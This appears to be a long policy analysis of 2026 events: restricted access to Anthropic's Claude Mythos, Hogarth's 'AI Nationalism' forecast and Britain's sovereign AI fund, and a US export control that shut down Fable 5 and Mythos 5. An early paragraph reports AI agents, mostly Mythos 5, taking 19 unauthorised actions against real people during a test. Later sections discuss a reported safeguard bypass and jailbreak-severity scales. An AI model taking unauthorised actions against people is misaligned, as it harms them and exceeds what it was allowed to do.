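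The volume of findings is itself a problem. *Mythos or mirage* (Jowers, 2026), a security vendor's blog post, argues that the excitement hides the operational burden such tools bring. Anthropic's experience partly supports this. By June, most of the delay for defenders came from checking, reporting and repairing flaws, and no longer from finding them.

Mythos Preview soon lost its lead. GPT-5.5 completed "The Last Ones" in three of ten attempts, as often as the first version of Mythos Preview that AISI tested, and according to Bailey's letter, Mythos is no longer the only model of its kind. Anthropic's newer models, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, matched or exceeded Mythos 5 across the company's internal security tests.

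In July 2026, during a test with open internet access and misuse filters switched off, AI agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them. AISI's *Incident Report* found no resulting harm. The incident indicates that a model can misbehave on its own, using the same abilities a criminal could misuse, and that choosing users carefully does not prevent this.

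### Who got access and who had to ask

The US National Security Agency was using Mythos by mid-April, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), even though the agency is part of the Defense Department. The department had moved in February to cut off Anthropic, Mythos's maker, and was arguing in court that the company's tools threatened national security.

European officials complained within two weeks of the announcement. Bloomberg's *Mythos Access Must Be Granted on Level Playing Field, Nagel Says* (2026) reports that Joachim Nagel, president of Germany's central bank, the Bundesbank, wanted all relevant institutions to have access so that competition would not suffer. Michael Theurer, the Bundesbank's chief supervisor, argued for access on security grounds. In an interview with Canepa (2026), in *EU should seek access to Anthropic's Mythos, Bundesbank says*, he said that German banks understood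 the threat but could not test which of their weaknesses the model would find. He urged the European Commission and European governments to make an official request to the company, "or rather the United States".

Anthropic proposed giving about 70 more organisations access to Claude Mythos, for a total of roughly 120. The White House objected, citing security and computing power, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*. Anthropic denied that computing power was a constraint, in a statement quoted in Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026), and said it was discussing additional users with the government.

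On 12 May, officials of Japan's three largest banks met US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent in Tokyo, and the American side signalled that it would look favourably on Japan's request to give the banks access to Claude Mythos, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Megabanks Seek Access to Mythos AI Model*. A day later, an unnamed source expected the banks to have the model in about two weeks, according to The Star's *Japan megabanks to gain access to Anthropic's Mythos in about two weeks* (2026).

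British banks were still waiting for access to Mythos in late May. Bailey said that Anthropic was willing to share the model on a trial basis but that the matter had got "caught up in the process with the US administration", according to iTnews' *UK banks still lack access to Mythos AI model*. The British government's safety institute had been measuring the model's ability to attack networks since April, but the country's banks could not use it to look for vulnerabilities in their own networks.

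On 2 June Anthropic extended Mythos access to about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries, including providers of power, water, healthcare and communications. It estimated that a major attack on most of them could affect more than 100 million people. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) notes that the company declined to name the new organisations. Capital Brief's *Anthropic expands Mythos to 200 organisations, Australia among new partners* repeats a list that the *Financial Times* got from a person familiar with the matter. The list includes Australia, Canada, New Zealand, Britain, eight other European countries, India, Japan and South Korea, along with NATO, the EU's cybersecurity agency and the Korean chipmakers Samsung and SK Hynix. It does not include China or any country in Africa or Latin America.

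Ten days later a US government order interrupted access to Anthropic's most advanced models. In July, Euronext reported that a British government adviser had said very few banks in Britain had received access, mainly the local operations of American lenders. The big British banks still had no date for access, although Britain was on the list from June. Anthropic said it had begun to offer Mythos 5 outside the United States and was coordinating further access with the US government. Bailey again called on the US to cooperate more.

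The ECB told banks to prepare without the model. Elderson advised them to search for weaknesses with the AI tools they already had and to watch what banks with access were fixing. On 7 July, it gave euro zone banks four months to draw up plans against AI-enabled attacks, a stricter approach than the Federal Reserve or the Bank of England took, according to Canepa in *ECB tells banks to bolster AI cyber defences*.

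In October, Anthropic moved to a system with three levels of access that security teams can apply for. It covers Mythos 5.1 and other recent models, and the members of Project Glasswing move into one of the levels.

### Time for defenders, and exposure elsewhere

The main argument for restricting access is that it gives defenders time. The independent developer Simon Willison considered the restriction necessary for this reason in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (2026), published on the day of the announcement. The time is useful only if defenders repair flaws before attackers obtain similar models. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have such models within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards. Open-weight models, which trail the leading models by some months, will eventually put these abilities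 beyond any developer's control.

How much the restriction harms other countries depends on which software has the flaw. When an American company uses Mythos to find a flaw in Linux and the maintainers fix it, a bank in Frankfurt that has never used Mythos can install the same fix. But nobody outside the bank is likely to search for flaws in the payment software that the bank wrote for itself 30 years ago. Theurer's complaint is strongest for systems of this kind, which are common in banking.

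If Elderson is right that a model can turn a published fix into an attack within hours, every repair that Glasswing shares also puts organisations that are slow to install it at risk, including excluded ones. The danger comes from attackers with a similar model, so it grows as such models spread. Access to Mythos would not remove it, but could help a bank decide which repairs to make first.

Security is another reason to keep the group small. If each organisation had a 1 in 1,000 chance of misusing its access or letting someone steal it, the chance of at least one failure would be about 5% with 50 organisations and 18% with 200. Participants use the model through servers that Anthropic or its cloud partners control, so the company can limit the damage by monitoring use and cutting off users. The risk is a reason to vet organisations carefully and set strict security requirements, but a much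 weaker reason to prefer a bank in New York to an equally secure one in London. American officials may, however, find it easier to investigate and punish misuse at home.

Restricting access made sense in April, when there were few vetted users and no adequate filters. The case for excluding foreign banks and utilities was weaker, and it weakened further as other models caught up. The delay also gave foreign governments a reason to want their own AI, since British banks had not received the model even though Anthropic was willing to share it.

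## The 2018 forecast of AI nationalism and Britain's response

Ian Hogarth's June 2018 essay *AI Nationalism* predicted that governments would compete over AI, protect their own companies and fear depending on other countries' technology. The British banks that waited for Mythos in 2026 were in the position he had warned about. Several of his predictions have come true, but he was wrong about American antitrust policy. Britain, his main example, now has a fund for sovereign AI, though it is small and has invested in a company owned by Google's parent.

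### From machine learning to an arms race

Hogarth described machine learning as an "omni-use" technology that affects almost every area of national policy. He expected it to upset relations between countries in three ways. New businesses would replace millions of jobs, and the country that invested most effectively could become the richest. Cyberattacks and autonomous weapons could give an early investor military supremacy. More general AI would also speed up science, so a country might, for instance, build the first working fusion reactor. Hogarth thought this last effect might be the most destabilising.

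The seven leading AI companies were all American or Chinese, which gave other countries an extra reason to worry. Those countries would lose jobs to automation but collect little tax from the companies that profited. Hogarth quotes the investor Kai-Fu Lee, who expected such countries to become economically dependent on whichever power supplied their software.

Hogarth expected governments to respond with protectionism and investment. The largest technology companies spent 20 to 30 billion dollars on AI in 2016, far more than any state. But governments can move fast once they see a threat. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb, went from no staff to more than 100,000 within three years. Hogarth wrote that if states treated AI the same way, total investment could rise 10- to 100-fold and AI would probably advance faster. He called the competition between states an arms race,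 mostly as a figure of speech.

Safety concerns could intensify the race too. Hogarth expected leading labs to stop publishing some research to keep it from terrorists and hostile states. This secrecy favours the largest countries and companies, and gives everyone else another reason to build their own AI. Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos had much the same effect, although it held back a model rather than research.

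### Nine policy tools

Hogarth listed nine things that a government can do to advance its interests in AI, starting with those that governments had used most often:

1. Fund research and universities.
2. Shape standards and regulation to suit domestic concerns and companies.
3. Subsidise venture capital.
4. Invest directly in key companies.
5. Become a major customer of domestic champions.
6. Block foreign takeovers of domestic AI companies.
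7. Block foreign investment in them.
8. Block partnerships between them and foreign companies.
9. Nationalise them.

He expected governments to make much more use of the tools near the bottom of the list, which restrict what companies and their owners may do. The list does not include export controls, which the United States used in June 2026 to cut foreign users off from two American models.

### Defensive patriotism and a global public good

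Hogarth predicted AI nationalism but called nationalism "a dangerous path". He borrowed a distinction from George Orwell, who in 1945 defined patriotism as devotion to a place and a way of life that one has no wish to force on others, and nationalism as inseparable from the desire for power. Hogarth thought a defensive "AI Patriotism" would probably be good for smaller countries in the short term.

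In the long term he wanted AI to become a global public good, like GPS or the English language, under a non-profit world organisation that he described as a cross between Wikipedia and the United Nations. He considered this unrealistic for now, but believed it would become more likely if countries such as Britain, Canada, Singapore and South Korea grew stronger, because they would then have a say in global decisions about AI.

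The essay gives little argument for that last step. A country that has spent billions on its own companies has something to protect and may be less willing to share it. Orwell's distinction is also hard to apply in practice because it depends on intentions. A rival government that sees Britain funding military AI cannot tell whether the purpose will stay defensive.

### How the forecast has held up

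State spending has grown, as Hogarth expected. In 2018 he cited a £600 million British plan over an unspecified period and a €1.5 billion French plan over four years. In June 2026 Britain announced a £1.1 billion plan for AI hardware alone, according to the UK government's *A decisive shift to power British AI*. The US CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 provided about $52 billion for the semiconductor industry, whose chips are used for AI and much else.

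Britain has not come close to the spending that Hogarth imagined. He asked what would happen if the country spent something like its annual defence budget, then £45 billion, on AI. The AI measures in the October 2026 Budget came to a little over £700 million, according to *Budget Bytes* (2026) by techUK, a trade association for technology companies. AI has advanced very quickly since 2018, but companies paid for most of that progress, so the progress is weak evidence that competition between states speeds up AI development.

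Governments have also blocked more deals. Two months after the essay appeared, the US Congress extended the government's review of foreign investment to some minority stakes in technology companies. Since January 2025, US rules have also restricted investment in Chinese AI companies. Britain's National Security and Investment Act 2021 lets ministers block or reverse acquisitions on security grounds and requires buyers to notify the government of many AI deals. In 2022 ministers used the Act to stop the University of Manchester from licensing vision-sensor technology to a company in Beijing. They also ordered the Chinese-owned company Nexperia to sell most of its stake in a Welsh chip factory it had already bought. Hogarth had predicted that political leaders would consider reversing acquisitions as well as blocking them.

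Hogarth wrongly predicted that Washington would not take antitrust action against Google and Amazon, because it would care more about strengthening its position against China. He cited notes for a Senate hearing in which Mark Zuckerberg planned to argue that a break-up of Facebook "strengthens Chinese companies". But the US Justice Department sued Google in October 2020, and the Federal Trade Commission and 17 states sued Amazon in September 2023. Both lawsuits came while rivalry with China was growing. In August 2024 a federal judge, Amit Mehta, ruled in *United States v. Google* that the company had illegally maintained a monopoly in search. He later declined to make Google sell its Chrome browser, but his reasons concerned competition, including from new AI products.

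OpenAI, which Hogarth named as a step towards AI as a public good, has also moved away from that idea. It was a non-profit when he wrote, but it created a for-profit arm in 2019 and now competes to sell the most capable models.

### DeepMind and the companies that Britain let go

Google bought the London AI company DeepMind in 2014 for £400 million, before DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat a world champion at the game of Go. Hogarth thought DeepMind was arguably the most important AI lab in the world and that Britain would be better off if the company were still independent. He asked whether the government should have blocked the sale, and even whether it should buy DeepMind back.

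He also set out the case for the sale. DeepMind had no revenue in 2014, and he estimated that it would have needed close to half a billion dollars over the next four years to do the same work alone. Few investors were offering that much. If the government had blocked the sale without replacing Google's money, DeepMind might have remained British but been unable to do much of its research.

Hogarth named five other British companies that were growing fast and still independent, and asked what the government would do if a large foreign company made an offer for one of them. In 2024 the Japanese group SoftBank bought one of the five, the chip designer Graphcore, and the American investment firm Thoma Bravo bought another, the cybersecurity company Darktrace. By then ministers had the legal power to stop such sales, but they allowed both. Britain has so far used this power mainly to keep technology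 from China, whereas Hogarth's chief example was a sale to an American company.

### The Sovereign AI Unit

Hogarth later took a government post and now chairs the AI Security Institute, which tested Mythos. In April 2026, the government adopted the investment policy he had called for, launching the Sovereign AI Unit with £500 million. The UK government's *AI firms pioneering drug discovery, cheaper supercomputing and more get first backing* describes a body that works like a venture capital fund. The unit buys stakes in young companies, gives them free time on state supercomputers, and gets them visa decisions within a working day. In return for computing time, some companies gave the unit the first right to invest in them later.

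Its first investment was in Callosum, whose software lets different kinds of chips work together. It also invested in Ineffable Intelligence, whose founder, David Silver, was one of the main scientists at DeepMind. In November the fund joined other investors in backing Fractile, a chip designer, and Agon, which builds simulated battlefields for training and testing military AI. By then the Budget had added £140 million, with £60 million for investments and £80 million for research contracts, according to the Cabinet Office's *Sovereign AI and British Business Bank invest in British firm*.

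These sums are too small to produce another DeepMind. Hogarth estimated the cost of four years of independence at half a billion dollars, about three quarters of the fund's original budget at 2026 exchange rates. The fund typically invests between £1 million and £10 million. Fractile raised over £500 million in a single round, as much as the fund started with, at a valuation of more than £5 billion. The Cabinet Office does not disclose how much the state paid, but £10 million would have bought about 0.2% of the company.

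The offer of computing time is small as well. Each company can get up to 1 million hours of AI chip time, which a cluster of 10,000 chips would use up in just over four days. Pre-training a leading model takes far more. The unit can help a company train a specialised model, but Britain would need far more computing power to build one that rivals the best American models.

A small stake also gives the government little say over who buys the company next. The fund requires companies to have a meaningful presence in Britain, which can mean their founders, leadership, headquarters or a large share of their staff, but it does not require British ownership. It has invested in Isomorphic Labs, which DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis started in London to design medicines with AI. The UK government's *Government’s Sovereign AI invests in British-founded AI company* presents this as support for Britain's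 AI sector. But Isomorphic belongs to Alphabet, Google's parent company, as The Straits Times' *Burnham picks Narayan as first British AI minister to attend Cabinet* notes. The investment may bring jobs and good medicines, but a foreign company still controls the technology.

Britain uses other tools on Hogarth's list alongside direct investment. The state-owned British Business Bank subsidises venture capital by putting money into private funds. Under the hardware plan, the state has also promised to buy £150 million of new kinds of chips from start-ups and British companies.

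### What ministers said about dependence

Liz Kendall, then technology secretary, set out the government's view of sovereignty in a speech on 28 April 2026, *Rebuilding Britain for the new world* (Kendall, 2026). She rejected isolation and said that Britain would keep using the best technology from abroad. It would reduce excessive dependence in the areas that mattered most and become an "indispensable partner" in others, such as chip design. A country that supplies something others need has leverage if they threaten to cut it off. Kendall also wanted Britain to work with other middle-sized powers on standards for the use of AI, which is close to what Hogarth had hoped for.

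The American restrictions of June 2026 tested this theory. According to Computer Weekly's *US Anthropic restrictions dent UK tech sovereignty ambition*, a report by the House of Commons science committee used them to argue that leverage might not be enough. Leverage works only if the other government considers Britain's response before it acts and Britain is willing to withhold something in return. Britain would harm itself by withholding chip designs from an ally that also supplies its AI models and cloud services.

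Andy Burnham became prime minister in July and gave the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, a place at Cabinet meetings, but on the same day he abolished the technology department and split control of the Sovereign AI fund between two other departments. Hogarth warned that civil servants leave when governments reorganise at random, according to Raconteur's *Does Burnham’s AI gamble risk UK tech ambition?*. In October Narayan said in HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) that Britain could not "rely entirely on technology built overseas".

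The same Budget shows how hard that reliance is to avoid. One of its main projects is a laboratory that will use AI to prepare for new pathogens. The government is contributing £100 million, while OpenAI and Anthropic are providing up to £200 million in credits and access to their models. This is international cooperation on safety, but it leaves a British security project dependent on two American companies.

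### Who gains from AI nationalism?

In September 2026, British technology executives asked the state to invest £20 billion in sovereign AI, 40 times the Sovereign AI Unit's first budget (Woollacott, 2026, *UK tech execs call for £20 billion investment in sovereign AI*). A trade body for British AI companies warned that the country could become a "vassal state" (IT Pro, 2026, *Autumn Budget 2026*). Both groups may be right about the danger, but their members would also receive much of the money.

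The AI Now Institute, an American research group that studies the power of technology companies, published *AI Nationalism(s)* (2024), a collection of essays on the industrial policies of several countries. The institute argues that nationalist policy mainly serves the largest firms, chiefly because they own the infrastructure. Amba Kak, who co-directs the institute, wrote with colleagues in 2023 that nearly every start-up and research lab depends on computing from Microsoft, Amazon or Google. A start-up that receives government money to train a model may therefore spend much of it renting computing power from these firms.

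Britain's programme only partly supports this argument. The stake in Isomorphic helps an Alphabet subsidiary, and Alphabet's investment fund CapitalG also invested in Fractile. But most of the companies the Sovereign AI Unit has backed are young and independent, and free time on state supercomputers saves them some of the rent they would otherwise pay large cloud companies. How a government spends the money therefore affects who gains from it.

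A second criticism, made by Leach (2026) in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, is that the industry uses AI nationalism to argue for light regulation. Leach studied 15 hours of testimony from six hearings on AI that a US Senate subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. The study sorted the witnesses by the interests they represented, then grouped passages of testimony into themes. Three ideas dominated: AI will bring enormous benefits, its development is inevitable, and American companies are building it in line with American values and interests. Leach calls the last idea AI nationalism, a broader use of the term than Hogarth's.

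An executive of the chipmaker Nvidia told senators to weigh security and misuse against preserving the American lead. The head of Deep Media, which makes software to detect faked video, contrasted America's market-driven approach with China's state-driven one and warned against copying Chinese rules. Senator Chris Coons worried that Chinese AI would reinforce the values of the Communist Party. Leach concludes that such talk makes stricter regulation look un-American and shuts out criticism.

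The quotations show that companies made this argument, but they are weaker evidence that senators learned it from the companies. Coons spoke at the first hearing, while the Nvidia executive testified at the third and the head of Deep Media at the fifth, according to the study's witness list. Leach also looked specifically for ideas that the industry had shaped, and did not count how often each one came up. The study counts ten industry witnesses but gives the total number of witnesses as 21 in one place and 16 in another, so the industry's share was either just under half or almost two thirds.

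### The security case

Some of the strongest British demands for sovereign AI come from politicians who distrust large technology companies. The Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee criticised the government for being too comfortable relying on Palantir, Microsoft and Amazon. The committee's *Rewiring the state* (2026) called dependence on overseas providers a weakness that adversaries could exploit. A month later, its *Government must set out strategy to achieve sovereign AI capabilities* warned that Britain "may not be able to count on its allies" for critical technology. These politicians do not sell AI, and the American restrictions had just shown that access could be cut off.

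Britain also has to defend its own computers. In October 2026 a flaw in PHP, a programming language behind many websites, led to the temporary loss of 32 government services, according to LBC's *Tech tycoons must not be allowed to ‘let rip’ with AI*. OpenAI's technology had found the flaw, and British cybersecurity officials worked with the company to limit the damage. A country without such experts would have had more trouble responding, but Britain also relied on a foreign company to share what it knew.

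A real security need does not justify every investment made in its name. Cosine, which received computing time from the Sovereign AI Unit, makes programming tools that can run entirely on a customer's own machines. A ministry that used them could keep working if an American company had to withdraw its service. A stake in a drug-design company may be a good investment, but it does not offer this protection. The October Budget's AI package included more than £415 million for security and £140 million for Sovereign AI. The security money included £120 million for the AI Security Institute, whose published tests of American models are useful to other countries as well as to Britain.

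## The June 2026 US export control on two AI models

In June 2026 the US government used export-control law to bar foreign nationals from two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. It had previously applied that law to AI mainly through limits on chips. Anthropic could not tell which of its users were foreign, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans. The public got Fable 5 back after nineteen days. The episode showed that the US government could, with a single letter, cut off access to a leading model in every country that used it.

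### From a voluntary scheme to a shutdown

On 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It gave security agencies 60 days to develop a classified test of AI models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency would decide which models were capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework through which a developer could give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners". The developer and the government would select these partners together. The order stated that nothing in this part authorised a mandatory licence for releasing AI models.

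Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model, a week later, on 9 June. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards against use for hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for defensive security work. Researchers at Amazon then reported a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards.

On Friday 12 June, at 5:21 pm in Washington, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. The letter required the company to get a government licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, anywhere in the world, and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The requirement also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the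 US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day, that it disagreed but would comply, and it disabled both models for all customers.

Lutnick eased the restrictions on Mythos 5 for selected organisations on 26 June. He lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July.

### The law behind the letter

Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter, which privately notifies one company that it now needs a licence for a particular kind of export. The requirement takes effect at once, whereas a general rule usually goes through public notice and comment first. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, the Commerce Department had sent such letters fairly regularly to restrict exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, but had never sent one this broad.

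The letter cited two provisions. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations allows the department to require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. Lutnick gave this risk as his reason, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

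The second provision fits a worldwide ban poorly. It concerns particular users in particular countries, but the letter applied to every foreign person, regardless of country or purpose. The government could answer that diversion, in which a permitted buyer passes an item to a forbidden one, can happen through any country. Even so, the law firm Mayer Brown found no precedent for using these grounds so broadly, in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Two Democratic and two Republican members of Congress questioned the use of the other provision. They asked whether the department had followed the consultation and public-notice process that the Act requires for emerging technologies, in *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026).

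Under the US "deemed export" rule, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States counts as an export to that person's country of citizenship or permanent residence. The rule exists because people can take knowledge home with them. If an Indian engineer without US permanent residence studied a controlled model's weights in San Francisco, this could legally count as an export to India.

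It is much less clear that someone who merely uses a model receives an export. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, distinguishes between controlling a model's weights, its dangerous answers, and any access to the running model. Weights fit the law best, but they stay on Anthropic's servers, so controlling them would affect some employees and hardly any customers. Dangerous answers might count as technology too, because the rules cover information necessary to develop or use controlled items, such as equipment for cyberattacks. That theory could justify blocking certain answers, but it is a weak basis for blocking all access, including a foreign user's request for help with a tax form.

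Lutnick's letter went furthest in treating access itself as an export. But the department had said in three published opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, that a customer who uses a program over the internet, without receiving its code or technology, does not receive an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that the department did not already have that power.

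The government's best reply is that access can leak some of a model's abilities through distillation, even if nobody copies the weights. In distillation, a rival asks a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* responds by comparing chatbots to ordinary software. A skilled programmer can sometimes reconstruct a program's source code from the version that runs on a computer, but the deemed-export rule does not cover that version. If the possibility of such laborious extraction does not make sharing a program an export, it is hard to see why the possibility of distillation should make access to a chatbot one.

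Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing among other things that the department had exceeded its powers. The government lifted the control a week later.

### Why a nationality rule stopped everyone

An AI company can often estimate where a user is, but location does not reveal citizenship. Anthropic cannot use location to tell a French student in Boston from an American student in the next room. The order took effect immediately, and the company had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time.

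Even an accurate nationality check would have allowed many violations. Suppose 10 million people in the United States used Fable 5 and 5% were foreign nationals. A check that identified 99% of those 500,000 people would still have missed 5,000, and Anthropic risked penalties for such errors. Many people also reach a model through another company's product, so Anthropic may not know who they are. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) attributes the problem to applying rules for single transfers to a service that is always available.

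Rozenshtein points out that the ban on foreign staff could also exclude some of the researchers Anthropic needed to fix the fault that worried the government.

With more notice, Anthropic could have asked some customers for identity documents, although many people would object to showing it their passports. The letter of 26 June avoided this problem by approving whole organisations, including their foreign employees. That approach works for a power company, whose staff are known, but not for a product open to the public.

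### Rules based on purpose or safeguards

Nationality is also a poor predictor of who will misuse the models. A nationality check lets an American criminal use them but blocks a security engineer at a Belgian hospital. The government could have made access depend on what the user intends to do, or on how well the model refuses dangerous requests.

| Basis of the rule | What the company has to check | Whom it affects | Main weakness |
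|---|---|---|---|
| Nationality | The user's citizenship or residence status | All foreign users, friendly or hostile | Misses domestic criminals; very hard to check online |
| Purpose | What the user intends to do | Anyone with a forbidden aim | Users can lie, and defenders make many of the same requests as attackers |
| Safeguards | How reliably the model blocks dangerous requests | Anyone who makes a request that looks dangerous | Some attacks get through, and harmless requests get blocked |

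A purpose rule suits a small programme such as Glasswing, where Anthropic knows the organisations and can watch what they do. For hundreds of millions of users, a safeguard rule is more practical because it applies to the request regardless of who sends it.

Fable 5 already worked partly in this way. Smaller AI systems called classifiers check each exchange and block requests that seem to ask for help with hacking. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company set them to block many requests that were probably harmless, so that someone who got slightly past the filter would still be far from anything dangerous.

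Because dangerous requests are rare, this margin blocks far more harmless requests than dangerous ones. Suppose 100 out of every million requests are dangerous, and a classifier catches 99% of those but also blocks 1% of harmless ones. It would stop 99 dangerous requests and about 10,000 harmless ones. A stricter filter catches a few more attacks but frustrates many more programmers. A government that sets a safeguard rule must therefore decide how many harmless requests it will allow to be blocked, as well as how many attacks it will tolerate.

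It also needs an agreed way to judge a failure. No AI model resists every attempt to get round its safeguards, and Anthropic thinks complete resistance is probably impossible. If any successful attempt were grounds for withdrawal, no company could release a model. Anthropic and several partners, including Amazon, Microsoft and Google, have begun drafting a scale that rates a method of getting round safeguards by how much it gives an attacker beyond what existing tools offer, how many different kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to turn it into a real attack, and how easily someone can find it. A regulator could set a repair deadline for each level of severity and require withdrawal only at the highest.

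Companies should not write such a scale alone, since they have a commercial interest in rating failures as minor. But with a public scale, Anthropic, Amazon and the government would at least have known what they were disagreeing about in June.

### The terms of the return

The easing of 26 June helped only the organisations on a list attached to Lutnick's letter. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that the letter exempted these organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees, and that Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time". The listed organisations were American and operated or defended critical infrastructure. Fable 5, the version of the model with strong safeguards, remained under control. The more dangerous version came back first because the government trusted a short list of users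 more than it trusted Anthropic's filters.

To restore access to Fable 5, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported method in over 99% of cases. It also blocks more harmless programming requests than before. The company says the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US safety institute, tested the old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong.

Lutnick's letter of 30 June records that Anthropic also agreed to look for and deal with security risks, report malicious activity to the government, and cooperate on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models, DW reports. The department kept the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments, according to Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman of Reuters.

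Anthropic separately published four commitments of its own:

- It will give government testers early access to its most capable models and their safeguards, with its own technical staff to help them.
- It will tell the government quickly about serious ways round those safeguards, and share the repairs so that officials can test them.
- It will provide staff and computing power for joint research.
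- It will work towards a voluntary security standard for all frontier developers.

Several of these commitments could improve safety. For example, a tester who sees the safeguards as well as the model can look for weak points between them. But Anthropic made the commitments only to the US government, so they do not oblige it to tell Britain or Japan about a serious failure, although people there use the same model. The promise about future models also gives the US government continuing influence over the company without a new law.

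### The administration's defence and its critics

The administration described the control as a last resort. According to Rozenshtein's summary, David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said that a trusted partner had shown officials a serious weakness in the model, and that Anthropic had refused their request to repair or withdraw it. *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that a senior official blamed the company's "recklessness". On this account, Anthropic put sales before security and left the government no other fast option. An is-informed letter can take effect the same afternoon, while writing a proper rule takes months.

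Anthropic disputed how serious the weakness was. It tested older and less capable models on the same material and found that several could identify the same software flaws. Every model it tested, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot, could reproduce the one demonstration of an attack. If that is right, switching off Fable 5 did not reduce what an attacker with access to any of the other models could do.

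The company was defending its own product, though, and the comparison covers only the examples in Amazon's report. The same method might have unlocked something worse that nobody had tried. Officials could reasonably have wanted to check this before leaving the model online, but they published no evidence that the method had unlocked anything worse. Kessler, a Commerce Department official who answered a House committee's questions about the decision, declined to confirm or deny a report about the role of Amazon's chief executive, according to S&P Global. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power.

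Critics from the left and the free-market right objected mainly to the process. The R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* argues that the letter in effect imposed the mandatory approval that the president's order had disclaimed ten days earlier. The Cato Institute, also free-market, doubts that Congress meant these laws to cover AI models. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) accepts that a government may need to restrict a dangerous model, but warns that secret criteria would let a president favour friendly companies and punish others.

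That suspicion had some basis. Anthropic was already fighting the Pentagon in court after refusing to drop contract terms that barred the use of its models for domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. Defence secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the letter when it became public, and the government reportedly had no plans to control other companies' models with similar abilities. But Lutnick lifted the order within three weeks, and OpenAI soon faced restrictions as well. Punishment is therefore a less convincing explanation for the whole episode, though a wish to punish Anthropic may have made officials harsher at the start.

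Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block unsafe models under a law with clear standards, but it objected to the evidence and method behind the export control. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* (2026) finds that the United States has no clear, public process for restricting a private company's model. The administration could begin to create one on its own, but only Congress could make it binding on the next president.

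The shutdown probably did little for safety. Its main identifiable benefit was the improved classifier, and an order to repair Fable 5 by a fixed date might have been enough to achieve that. If Sacks is right that Anthropic refused a polite request, some pressure was necessary, but not a ban on foreigners. Including Mythos 5 is hardest to justify by the reported weakness, because that model had fewer safeguards to get round and Anthropic had already vetted its few users. Switching it off deprived those users of a defensive tool for two weeks and made no difference to criminals, who had no authorised access to it.

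Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* goes further and concludes that the order did not improve safety at all. That overlooks one possible gain. Developers now know that the government will act on a reported weakness, so they have a stronger reason to repair one quickly. They may also have become more careful about whom they tell, because Amazon's report led to the withdrawal of a partner's main product. The next company that finds a fault in a model it depends on may hesitate to tell officials.

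### GPT-5.6 and the unpublished framework

Without waiting for a letter, OpenAI showed the government its plans for GPT-5.6 and the model's abilities before releasing it. On 26 June it gave access only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. Sam Altman, its chief executive, called the limited launch "bad news" and said the government had requested it. RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that OpenAI did not want this kind of access process to become the long-term default. *Coleman's AI Policy Update (August 3–7, 2026)* reports that the administration approved a broad launch on 8 July and that the model became public the next day.

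The government delayed the public release by less than two weeks without using a legal order. The framework under which it might have requested the delay did not yet exist. But the company had just seen the Commerce Department shut down a competitor's best models, so it had good reason to agree. On the day of the limited launch, the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) described the voluntary programme as an involuntary approval regime in practice.

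The government completed the framework in early August but chose not to publish it, so most of what outsiders know comes from leaks. According to people briefed at the White House and quoted in Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, but defines neither clearly. During the 30-day review, the developer must keep the model in a high-security environment, limit its own employees' access and log everyone who uses it.

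The framework leaves out open-weight models. This may help American companies compete with Chinese ones, but it removes the review where it could matter most, because nobody can recall an open-weight model after its release.

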